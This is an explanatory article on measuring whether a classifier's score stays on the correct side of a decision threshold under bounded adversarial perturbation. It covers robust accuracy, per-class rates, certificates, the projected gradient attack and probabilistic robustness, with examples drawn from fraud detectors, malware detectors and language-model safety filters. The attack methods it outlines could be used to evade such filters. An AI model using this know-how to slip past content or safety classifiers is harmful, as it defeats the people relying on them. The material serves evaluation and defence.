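# Measuring whether a classifier's probability stays on the correct side of a threshold under bounded perturbation

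## Classifier scores, decision thresholds and bounded perturbations

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments, or harmful and harmless messages. Most classifiers first compute a score s(x), the probability that the input x belongs to the positive class (by convention the class someone is looking for, such as fraud). They then classify x as positive if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a fixed threshold. A bank with τ = 0.9 blocks a payment that scores 0.93 and lets through one that scores 0.88.

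Very small changes to an input can change its score a lot, and people who gain from a wrong decision have reason to look for such changes. A family of metrics stricter than ordinary accuracy therefore measures whether the score stays on the correct side of τ for every input that an adversary could substitute for x within a set limit on the size of the change.

By 2004, spammers were adding innocent words to their messages to get past simple filters. Current research on such attacks dates from about 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that made the network output that label. They succeeded with every network and every image they tried. Random noise that made handwritten digits barely readable to a person still left about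 half of the network's answers correct, but deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large left none correct. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, used a similar search to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the definition that became standard: inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that lead the model to a confident wrong answer.

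Much of the later work dealt with images and many classes, where the decision is the class with the highest probability. Fraud detectors and safety filters instead depend on a threshold that someone chooses. Models screen payments because checking every one by hand would cost too much, as Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *FraudBench*. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests that developers use its harm scores to filter content, send requests to a human reviewer or act against accounts. In such systems, an input's score may stay at or above 0.5 under every permitted change and still fall below 0.9, so a robustness claim means little without a stated threshold τ.

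### From log-odds to a decision

A neural network does not produce a probability directly. In the two-class case its last layer gives a real number z, the log-odds, which can take any value. The logistic function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and in reverse, z = log(s / (1 − s)).

Log-odds z of 0, 2, 4 and 6 give scores s of 0.5, 0.88, 0.982 and 0.9975, so equal steps in z change s less as s approaches 0 or 1. Because s always rises with z, a threshold on the score is also a threshold on the log-odds. For example, s ≥ 0.9 is equivalent to z ≥ 2.20, and s ≥ 0.02 is equivalent to z ≥ −3.89.

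With several classes, the network outputs a number z_k (a logit) for each class k, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j. For two classes, this reduces to the logistic function of the difference between the two logits. Some safety filters built on language models work this way. The guard model in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) answers "safe" or "unsafe" in its first token. The system applies softmax to the logits of that token and compares the probability of "unsafe" with a threshold τ that the operator can set.

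Other systems offer several thresholds. Google's *Safety settings* for the Gemini models let a developer block content with a high probability of being unsafe, at least a medium probability, or at least a low one. *FlexGuard* (2026) scores content from 0 to 100 and sets the cut-off at 20, 40 or 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. A message that scores 45 is therefore a violation under the moderate setting but acceptable under the loose one.

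### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of one half makes sense only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, work with two costs. A false alarm, meaning a positive decision on a negative example, costs c. A miss costs 1 − c, and correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose x is positive with probability p. A positive decision is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c, and the expected cost of a negative decision is p(1 − c). The positive decision is at least as cheap when

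c − pc ≤ p − pc, that is, when p ≥ c.

So the best threshold is c itself.

The cost 1 − c applies when acting costs c for everyone and failing to act on a true case costs 1. A miss then has a net cost of 1 − c because it avoids the cost of acting. Flores and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, a drug that doctors prescribe to women at raised risk of breast cancer. Guidelines and papers put the treatment threshold at a risk of 1.66, 2 or 3 percent. A doctor who uses a 2 percent threshold in effect counts the burden of the drug as one fiftieth of the harm of leaving a true case untreated.

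This argument assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that a fraction p of the inputs that receive a score of p are positive. If the score is too high or too low, the threshold that minimizes expected loss moves away from c.

Many operators start from error rates instead of costs. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of positive examples with s(x) ≥ τ, and the false positive rate is the share of negative examples with s(x) ≥ τ. Raising τ never increases either rate. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports the tradeoff for email, with the threshold set by conformal calibration, which uses held-out legitimate messages to cap the false positive rate. With Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, supplying the scores, the false positive rate fell from 0.040 to 0.008 and recall fell from 0.938 to 0.875. That means 32 fewer false alarms per thousand legitimate emails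 and 63 more missed detections per thousand bad ones. Content filters in production also run at a small false positive rate because blocking harmless traffic annoys users, according to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026). This usually requires a higher τ, which reduces the margin by which harmful inputs score above the threshold.

### What the adversary may change

The perturbation set of x is the set of all inputs that an adversary may substitute for it. Usually it contains every x′ within a distance ε of x, where ε is the radius and a norm supplies the distance:

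- Under the ℓ∞ norm, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε means that no single coordinate (a pixel value, say) changes by more than ε. In two dimensions the set is a square.
- Under the ℓ2 norm, ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squared differences. In two dimensions the set is a disc.

A perturbation radius can be interpreted only if its norm is stated. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, has 3,072 values, and a common ℓ∞ radius is 2/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two steps of an ordinary 8-bit pixel value. An adversary who changes all 3,072 values by that much produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 0.43. Under the same ℓ2 limit, the adversary could instead change a single value by 111 steps.

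A decision's robustness depends on the worst-case score, the one in the perturbation set that most favours the wrong decision. For a positive example, this is the lowest score in the set, and the decision holds if it is at least τ. For a negative example, it is the highest score, which must be below τ. Robust accuracy at τ is the share of examples that meet the condition for their class.

As an example, a classifier with two input fields has log-odds z = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 2.5. The positive example x = (0.5, 0.5) has z = 2 and a score of s = 0.88. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the worst perturbation lowers x₁ by 0.3 and raises x₂ by 0.3. This lowers the log-odds by 0.3 × (3 + 4) = 2.1 and the score to 0.475. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.3, the log-odds can fall by at most 0.3 × √(3² + 4²) = 1.5, which lowers the score to 0.62. At τ = 0.5, a perturbation can therefore flip the decision under the ℓ∞ limit but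 not under the ℓ2 limit. At τ = 0.7 it can flip the decision under both limits, and at τ = 0.3 under neither.

Accuracy does not measure whether a classifier's decisions withstand small perturbations. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, constructed images that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line, with all pixels slightly brighter in one class and slightly darker in the other. A linear classifier that only adds up the pixel values gets every image right, but a shift in brightness too faint to notice flips its decision. The shift needed shrinks with the brightness difference between the classes.

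Norms suit pixels better than words or database fields. For text, it is often more natural to let the adversary change at most k words. Biggio and colleagues justify such a limit for spam by noting that too many changes would destroy the spammer's message. The perturbed input must also be a possible input. For images, every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, so the perturbation set is the part of the ball inside that range. For malware, the limits are one-sided because an attacker can add content to a PDF file but often cannot remove any without breaking the file.

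Financial records have the most elaborate rules. An amount must be positive, and a loan's instalment has to agree with its size, term and interest rate. A borrower can misstate some fields but cannot change others, such as credit-bureau records. Zeng and colleagues measured how much the handling of these rules affects the results of an attack, using a neural network and a large set of consumer loans. They first ran an attack that ignored the rules, then discarded every invalid record. On average, 3.7 valid records that flipped the decision remained. When they enforced the rules during the search and froze the fields a borrower cannot change, with the same ε, the count rose to 2,832.3. The first count was low because the search had been spent on impossible records, and an evaluator who saw only that count would have thought the model close to safe. The two kinds of limit can also have opposite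 effects. On a set of online card payments, enforcing validity during the search produced more successful attacks, while freezing the fields an attacker cannot change reduced them.

### Attacks and certificates

For a linear classifier, the formula above gives the worst-case score. Deep networks have no such formula, and finding their exact worst-case score is NP-complete (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*), so computing time can grow exponentially with network size. Evaluators therefore bound the score from above and below.

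An attack is a search for a harmful perturbation. The standard one is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick. For a positive example and an ℓ∞ limit it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the input, and move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction that lowers them.
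3. Project back into the set: reset any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value, or out of the valid range, to the nearest permitted value.

In symbols, x_(t+1) = Π(x_t − α · sign(∇z(x_t))), where Π is the projection. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 (Zeng and colleagues did so ten times), often from several starting points, and keeps the lowest score. For a negative example, the attacker reverses the sign of the step. The procedure does not use the threshold, so an evaluator can compare the score from one run with any τ. Biggio and colleagues pushed the score as low as possible because an attack that only just crosses the threshold stops working as soon as the operator moves the threshold slightly.

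If the search finds a score on the wrong side of τ, the decision is not robust, but a search that finds none may have missed one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that gradient methods were not missing much on those networks. They granted that isolated, far worse points could still exist. An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Fraud detection relies heavily on decision trees, whose output is a step function with no usable gradient, so a gradient attack on one leaves the input unchanged. Zeng and colleagues therefore discard such results and attack the trees with methods that need only the model's outputs.

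A certificate is a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes the decision. For a positive example, it is typically a proven lower bound on the score over the whole set. If that bound is at least τ, no attack within the set can change the decision. Some methods give this guarantee with certainty. Others, such as randomized smoothing, which averages the classifier's output over random noise, give it with a stated high probability. Most methods use a conservative bound because it is faster to compute, so a failed proof can mean either that the decision is fragile or that the bound was too loose.

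For a positive example, the worst-case score is at least the provable bound and at most the lowest score that an attack finds. Likewise, over a whole test set, robust accuracy is at least the share of examples with a certificate and at most the share classified correctly both before and after the attack.

The gap between the share of inputs that survive attacks and the share that a verifier can prove safe depends on the network. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 to make its robustness easier to prove. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, 68.38 percent of the test images survived a strong suite of attacks, and a verifier could prove 65.20 percent safe, which leaves about 3 percent undecided. (With ten classes the decision is the top class, but the logic is the same.) They had trained a second network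 of the same design only to withstand attacks, and 72.41 percent of the images survived. The verifier could prove almost nothing about this network, failing on each of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. The second network may well be more robust, but the true share of images on which it is safe could lie almost anywhere between zero and 72 percent.

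## Counting the inputs whose score stays on the correct side

Robust accuracy at τ counts a positive example as correct if min s(x′) ≥ τ and a negative example as correct if max s(x′) < τ, where x′ ranges over the example's perturbation set.

The unperturbed input x belongs to its own perturbation set, so an example the classifier gets wrong never counts toward robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is therefore never higher than ordinary ("clean") accuracy, and the two are equal at ε = 0. Increasing ε can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. Increasing τ can raise or lower it, because a higher threshold makes the condition harder to meet for positive examples and easier for negative ones.

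### A separate rate for each class

The robust true positive rate is the share of positive examples that meet their condition, and the robust true negative rate is the share of negative examples that meet theirs. If a fraction π of the examples are positive, then

robust accuracy = π × robust true positive rate + (1 − π) × robust true negative rate.

This average can hide a complete failure in a rare class. Suppose 1 percent of payments are fraudulent, fraudsters can push the score of every fraudulent payment below τ, and no permitted change raises a legitimate payment's score to τ. Robust accuracy is then 99 percent, although the system stops no fraudster who tries to evade it.

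Balanced test sets have the same problem in a milder form. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that a network trained to withstand attacks on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 71.9 percent for ships and 21.2 percent for cats. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated a related measure for each class, the average of a proven lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter a decision. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76 percent of the 17 CIFAR-10 models they examined, and models with better overall scores tended to have wider gaps between classes. One of their summary measures is the value for the weakest class. With two classes, the corresponding measure is the smaller of the two robust rates.

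Security researchers often perturb only the positive examples. The test set in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) contains altered copies of the malicious files but unaltered harmless files. The resulting accuracy therefore mixes a robust true positive rate with an ordinary true negative rate. This is reasonable if only malware authors have a motive to alter files, but someone may also want to cause a false alarm, for instance to get a competitor's program blocked. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) points out that evaluators can compute an evasion rate for harmless files too.

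The attack success rate, another common measure, depends heavily on which malware is in its denominator. If evaluators attack only the malware that the detector caught before the attack, the success rate equals 1 − (robust true positive rate ÷ true positive rate), and malware that the detector had already missed isn't counted. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a Windows malware detector at thresholds set by three false positive rates, against an attack that rewrites a program's control flow without changing what it does. The attack beat the undefended detector 13 percent of the time. Training on altered copies of recent malware cut this to 5.1 percent and left the true positive rate roughly unchanged. Also altering the older malware in the training data cut the success rate to 3.2 percent, but malware detection dropped by 32 to 44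 percent. The second defended detector therefore has a lower attack success rate than the first, but also a much lower robust true positive rate, because it misses so much malware even without an attack.

### A worked example

A logistic classifier has log-odds z = w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes them by w·δ, the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ limit every |δᵢ| is at most ε, so no term can exceed ε|wᵢ|, and

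w·δ ≤ ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

The perturbation δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ) reaches this bound, and its negative lowers the log-odds by the same amount, so the log-odds range from exactly z − ε‖w‖₁ to z + ε‖w‖₁. If x is so close to the edge of the valid range that the full perturbation is impossible, the true range is narrower and the formula undercounts robust examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) obtains the same maximum from the duality of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, and notes that many small effects can add up to more than the classifier's margin. If n input features have weights of average size m, the shift is εmn, which grows with n even though ε stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this perturbation with ε = 0.25 to a logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

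In this example, w = (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, so the largest shift is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The test set has three positive and three negative examples. In log-odds, the threshold is 0 for τ = 0.5 and 2.197 for τ = 0.9.

| Label | Log-odds | Range under perturbation | Decision at τ = 0.5 | Decision at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 3.0 | 2.7 to 3.3 | correct, stable | correct, stable |
| positive | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | correct, stable | wrong, stable |
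| positive | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 | correct, unstable | wrong, stable |
| negative | −2.0 | −2.3 to −1.7 | correct, stable | correct, stable |
| negative | −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.2 | correct, stable | correct, stable |
| negative | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | wrong, unstable | correct, stable |

An example counts towards robust accuracy if its decision is both correct and stable:

| Metric | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
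| Clean accuracy | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| Robust accuracy | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Decision stability | 4/6 | 6/6 |
| Robust true positive rate | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Robust true negative rate | 2/3 | 3/3 |

Robust accuracy is the same at both thresholds, although the robust true positive rate at τ = 0.9 is half its value at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.9 no permitted perturbation changes any decision, but the classifier misses two out of three positives, so a fully stable classifier can still often be wrong. An attack success rate computed only on the positives it detects would therefore be zero.

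### Stability ignores the label

Decision stability at τ is the share of examples whose decision is the same throughout the perturbation set. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) calls a classifier robust on x if and only if its decision there is correct and stable. Robust accuracy is therefore at most the smaller of clean accuracy and stability. Stability minus robust accuracy is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong whatever the adversary does. In the worked example, this share is 2/6 at τ = 0.9.

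The terminology varies between fields. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) use "local robustness" to mean that every perturbed version of an input gets the same class as the original, whether or not that class is correct. They note that this is called "stability" in ED-324/ARP6983, a draft standard for machine learning. Their networks detect signs of failure in satellite reaction wheels. A network that classified a failing wheel as healthy under every perturbation would have this property, so they report accuracy separately. An operator can measure stability on live traffic because it needs no labels.

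### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the probability that an adversary succeeds on a randomly drawn input. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, as *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) observes, and they differ over what counts as success. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare the new decision with. Write d(x) for the decision on x and y(x) for its true label. The adversary succeeds if some x′ in the perturbation set satisfies one of these conditions:

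- **Prediction change:** d(x′) ≠ d(x). On a test set, this risk is one minus decision stability.
- **Corrupted instance:** d(x′) ≠ y(x), the label of the original input. This risk is one minus robust accuracy.
- **Error region:** d(x′) ≠ y(x′), the label of the perturbed input itself.

All three agree if the classifier is right on every original input and no permitted perturbation changes a true label. Otherwise they can disagree, as three cases show:

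| Case | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed positive whose score stays below τ; the true label is constant | no success | success | success |
| A perfect classifier; the true label changes within the set | success | success | no success |
| A correct decision that never changes; the true label changes within the set | no success | no success | success |

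As a numerical example of the second row, suppose an input is a string of random bits and is positive exactly when its first three bits are all 1. The classifier uses this same rule, so it never makes an error, and the adversary may flip one bit. One flip can change the decision if the first three bits are 111 or contain exactly one 0, which covers four of the eight possible patterns. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks are therefore both 50 percent, while the error-region risk is zero.

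Diochnos and colleagues also found large differences between the definitions when a standard algorithm learned such rules from data. Their inputs had 100 bits. When the true rule involved 20 or more of them, positive inputs were so rare that the training sample contained none. The algorithm then almost always kept its starting rule, under which all 100 bits must be 1. An adversary has to flip about 50 bits to change that rule's decision, so the classifier looks robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. If the true rule has 20 bits, however, about 10 flips are enough to make an input positive while the learned rule still outputs "negative". The robustness under the error-region definition is therefore only about 10 bits.

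Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees a real mistake. But perturbed inputs usually have no labels, so *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-instance definition. Robust accuracy also uses this definition, so it depends on the assumption that the true label is constant across the perturbation set.

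### When the true label changes inside the set

The assumption that a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged fails easily for text. If an adversary may replace one word, the perturbation set of "I will not hurt him" includes "I will now hurt him". A good threat detector should classify the two sentences differently, but robust accuracy would count that as a failure.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the count can include images whose perturbed versions should get a different decision. They tested a digit classifier with a certificate for 87 percent of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Within that radius, they looked for versions of test images that people would read as a different digit. Their automated method started from the most similar training image of another class,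 after small rotations and shifts to align the two. They also made images by hand. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60 percent of the automated images and only 12 percent of the handmade ones. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed that the decision would not change, and for many of these images it should have changed.

An ε smaller than any change that alters the true label would solve this problem, but that limit differs from input to input and no simple norm tracks it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always respects the labels is as hard as solving the classification task. Evaluators can at least have people label a sample of perturbed inputs at the chosen ε. People gave a different label to 26 percent of the handmade images at a radius of 0.3 and to 88 percent at 0.4.

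### Distance to the nearest crossing

Instead of fixing ε and counting, an evaluator can measure how far each input is from the nearest input with a different decision. Fawzi and colleagues define robustness as the average of this distance. For the logistic classifier under an ℓ∞ limit the distance has a simple formula,

|z − t| / ‖w‖₁, where t = log(τ / (1 − τ)).

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives the formula for t = 0 and calls the result a certified radius. For deep networks, the radius a method can prove is usually shorter than the true distance.

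The average distance does not depend on the true labels. In the worked example it nearly doubles, from 0.38 at τ = 0.5 to 0.72 at τ = 0.9, while clean accuracy falls from 5/6 to 4/6. Szegedy and colleagues instead averaged the change needed to cause a misclassification, which is zero for an input the classifier already gets wrong. That average also rises, from 0.37 to 0.54, because the negatives' greater distance from the threshold outweighs the two missed positives. I would not use either average to decide whether a system is safe at a particular ε.

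The individual distances are more useful, because together they give robust accuracy at every ε. In the example at τ = 0.5, robust accuracy is 5/6 until ε reaches 0.067, then 4/6 until 0.167, then 3/6 until 0.333. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, plots this curve inverted, as the share of images that an attack defeats within each distance. It criticizes other benchmarks for reporting only one point on the curve, at an arbitrary distance. Two classifiers can rank differently at different values of ε.

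### Perturbing the probability model instead of the input

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, perturb the classifier's learned probabilities instead of its input, and consider how wrong those probabilities could be before the prediction changed. In their basic version, the classifier has learned a joint distribution p over classes and inputs. They replace p with (1 − ε)p + εq, where q may be any distribution, and look for the smallest ε that can change the prediction. This ε is a share of probability, not a distance between inputs.

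The most damaging q puts all its probability on the observed input paired with the runner-up class. If Δ is the gap between the joint probabilities of the top class and the runner-up, the prediction fails once ε ≥ (1 − ε)Δ, which first happens at ε = Δ / (1 + Δ). With continuous inputs, any single input usually has probability zero, so this ε is also zero.

Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, avoid that problem with another way of perturbing the distribution. Their metric works for any classifier that outputs class probabilities, and it needs only the two largest, p₁ and p₂:

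(p₁ − p₂) / p₁.

With two classes, this metric equals 1 − e^(−|z|), where z is the log-odds, so the positive example with log-odds of 3.0 gets 0.95. Multiplying both weights by 100 and adjusting b to keep this example's log-odds at 3.0 leaves the metric at 0.95. But an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 can then shift the log-odds by 30 instead of 0.3, which is more than enough to flip the decision.

The metric is instead meant to flag individual predictions that deserve less trust, and it seems to do that reasonably well. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, found that predictions with higher robustness values were more often correct, including under several other ways of perturbing the distribution. Lassance and De Bock warn that their own metric may favour overconfident predictions and recommend calibrating the classifier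 first.

### Constant classifiers and ties

A classifier that gives every input the same score is a useful test of a robustness metric. Its stability is 100 percent at any ε. It has no nearest crossing, which is why *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defines prediction-change robustness only for classifiers that are not constant. Its robust accuracy equals the share of inputs in the class it always predicts, so a detector that never flags anything scores 99 percent if 1 percent of inputs are positive. Separate robust rates for each class reveal the problem, since the detector scores 0 percent on positives and 100 percent on negatives.

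A classifier's decisions can also be constant at one threshold but not at others. If all its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.8, it makes only negative decisions at τ = 0.9, however much the scores vary. A similar problem arises in formal verification, where some properties apply only to inputs that a network classifies with high confidence. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) warns that low-confidence networks can be "vacuously safe" under such a property, because it rarely applies to them.

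The rule s(x) ≥ τ classifies a score of exactly τ as positive, so a positive example with a worst-case score of exactly τ counts as robust, and a negative example with the same worst-case score does not. Other conventions are common. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) treats a tie as an error for both classes, and Fawzi and colleagues assume that a perturbed input exactly on the boundary has changed its label.

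Ties are rare when scores vary continuously but common when a model outputs whole-number scores, when a decision tree has only a few possible outputs, or when clipping moves many scores to the same value. Rounding can break a tie in either direction. Suppose a positive input in the worked example has log-odds of 0.3, so its worst-case log-odds at ε = 0.1 are exactly 0. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 × 3 comes out slightly above 0.3, so the computed worst case is about −6 × 10⁻¹⁷. A program that compares log-odds with 0 rejects the input. If the program first converts the log-odds to a score, the result rounds to exactly 0.5 and the input passes.

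### Several classes

With more than two classes, a system can act on whichever class has the largest probability, or act on class k only if its probability p_k is at least τ. When τ is above one half, the threshold is the stricter condition, because a class with more than half of the probability must also have the largest probability. If a perturbation changes the probabilities of three classes from (0.92, 0.05, 0.03) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the top class stays the same, but a system with τ = 0.9 no longer acts on it. When τ is below one half, a class can pass the threshold without having the largest probability, and the class with the largest probability can fail to pass. With probabilities of (0.35, 0.40, 0.25), the first class passes τ = 0.3 although the second has a larger probability, and no class passes τ = 0.45.

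In terms of the logits z_k, class k has the largest probability if z_k exceeds every other logit, which takes one simple comparison per rival. The threshold condition instead pits class k against all its rivals together:

z_k − log(sum of e^(z_j) over all j ≠ k) ≥ log(τ / (1 − τ)).

Verification tools that work with linear constraints cannot easily handle the logarithm of a sum. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), which checks whether two networks agree wherever one of them is confident, instead tests whether z_k − z_j ≥ log(τ / (1 − τ)) for each rival class j. Every input that meets the confidence threshold τ passes these tests, so a proof of agreement on all inputs that pass also covers the confident ones.

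With more than two classes, a logit margin of log(τ / (1 − τ)) over every other class does not guarantee a probability of at least τ, so counting the inputs that meet this margin can overstate the number of robust examples. With logits of (2.3, 0, 0) and τ = 0.9, the first logit exceeds each of the others by 2.3, more than the required 2.197, but the first class's probability is only 0.83. To guarantee a probability of at least τ with K classes, pairwise tests need the larger margin log(τ / (1 − τ)) + log(K − 1), which is 2.89 here. With two classes, the extra term is zero and the pairwise test is equivalent to the threshold.

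## Random perturbations instead of the worst one

An example fails robust accuracy at τ if any input in its perturbation set gets the wrong decision. This is the right test when someone is looking for such an input. Sensor noise, image compression and typing errors are not chosen to cause a wrong decision, so an engineer worried about them wants to know how often they cause one.

Probabilistic robustness measures this. The evaluator picks a probability distribution over the perturbation set, such as uniform noise, and asks how likely a random perturbation δ is to leave the decision unchanged. For a positive example that the classifier gets right, this is

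P(s(x + δ) ≥ τ),

and one minus it is the crossing probability. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the approach to a 2018 paper by Webb and colleagues.

In the earlier worked example, with weights (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, the positive example with log-odds of 0.2 is not robust at τ = 0.5. Suppose instead that each coordinate receives independent uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The decision flips only if 2δ₁ − δ₂ < −0.2, which happens in a triangle at one corner of the square of possible perturbations. The triangle covers 1/16 of the square's area, so the decision stays the same with probability 15/16, or 93.75 percent.

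To turn such probabilities into a count, evaluators set a tolerance κ. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, count an example if its original decision is correct and its crossing probability is at most κ, where κ is below one half. They call the share of examples counted probabilistic robust accuracy. The example above passes at κ = 0.1 but fails at κ = 0.05.

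### Estimating the probability by sampling

For a deep network, the evaluator draws n random perturbations, runs the classifier on each and counts the crossings. If the crossing probability is q, the chance of seeing no crossing at all is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives an upper bound at 95 percent confidence:

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If 10,000 draws produce no crossing, the crossing probability is below about 0.0003. Larger tolerances require far fewer draws without a crossing, only 29 for κ = 0.1 and 299 for κ = 0.01.

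Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, found that estimates for small image networks took about 10,000 draws per input to settle. A linear classifier needs no sampling. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, a decision survives with probability

Φ(|z − t| / (σ‖w‖₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t is the threshold in log-odds. Han and colleagues approximate deep networks in the same way, with the gradient at x in place of w.

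Webb and colleagues estimated the probability of very rare crossings with multi-level splitting, which breaks the event into likelier steps. The evaluator estimates how often the score falls below an intermediate level, then how often draws from below that level reach the next one, and multiplies the estimates. For example, four steps with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.0001.

Random sampling can miss a harmful perturbation no matter how many draws an evaluator makes. Suppose the inputs that flip a decision fill a cube half as wide as the perturbation set along each of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. That cube takes up 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the set's volume, so random sampling would almost certainly never find it.

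### The choice of distribution

In high dimensions, uniform noise is a very mild test. If all n weights of a linear classifier have size m, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε shifts its log-odds by εmn. Uniform noise with the same limit produces a shift with a standard deviation of only εm√(n/3), because most of the random changes cancel out. The ratio is √(3n), which is 96 for a CIFAR-10 image.

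The gap is also large for deep networks, which are not linear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tested an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly without noise. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, it correctly classified 99.30 percent of uniformly perturbed images, but only 6.33 percent of the images after a ten-step projected gradient attack.

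Realistic faults can do much more damage than uniform noise. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, applied six kinds of random corruption to PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images in nine classes. A network with 90.68 percent clean accuracy was right 77.03 percent of the time after changes in colour saturation, 66.03 percent after defocus and 40.20 percent after motion blur. A larger network had higher clean accuracy but did about the same on saturation (76.89 percent) and motion blur (40.74 percent). A hospital that needs to know how blur affects a classifier would learn little from a single robustness figure for "random noise".

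Evaluators rarely know the true distribution of faults, so Wang and colleagues propose a non-parametric version of the metric, which takes the lowest probability over a family of distributions. If the family includes every distribution on the perturbation set, the lowest value is the worst-case result, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the most harmful perturbation. The metric is therefore informative only if the evaluator says what the family is.

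Their family consists of mixtures of Gaussians. A small network proposes low-resolution noise, which the method enlarges to image size and squeezes into the permitted range, and training adjusts the mixture to cause as many errors as it can. On the same CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 16/255, the results were:

| Perturbation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.26% |
| Learned noise that may depend on the image | 84.17% |
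| Learned noise that is the same for all images | 73.25% |
| Learned noise that may depend on the true label | 64.88% |
| Projected gradient attack | 0.05% |

Wang and colleagues prove that noise tailored to each image can do at least as much harm as noise that ignores the image. Their table shows that the tailored noise did less harm in the experiment, so the search must have missed worse distributions. Its estimates can therefore be too high, as with a failed attack, although Wang and colleagues call them conservative.

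### Averages and tolerances

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object to κ because a looser tolerance gives a higher score, which makes results at different tolerances hard to compare. Their alternative, tower robustness, is the probability that the classifier decides correctly on a random perturbation of a random example. The name comes from the tower law, by which averaging the per-example probabilities gives this overall probability.

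They bound it through hypothesis tests. For each example, an exact binomial test checks whether the share of wrong decisions under uniform noise is at most κ, with an error rate of α. If a share P of the examples pass, tower robustness is at least

(1 − κ)(P − α) / (1 + α).

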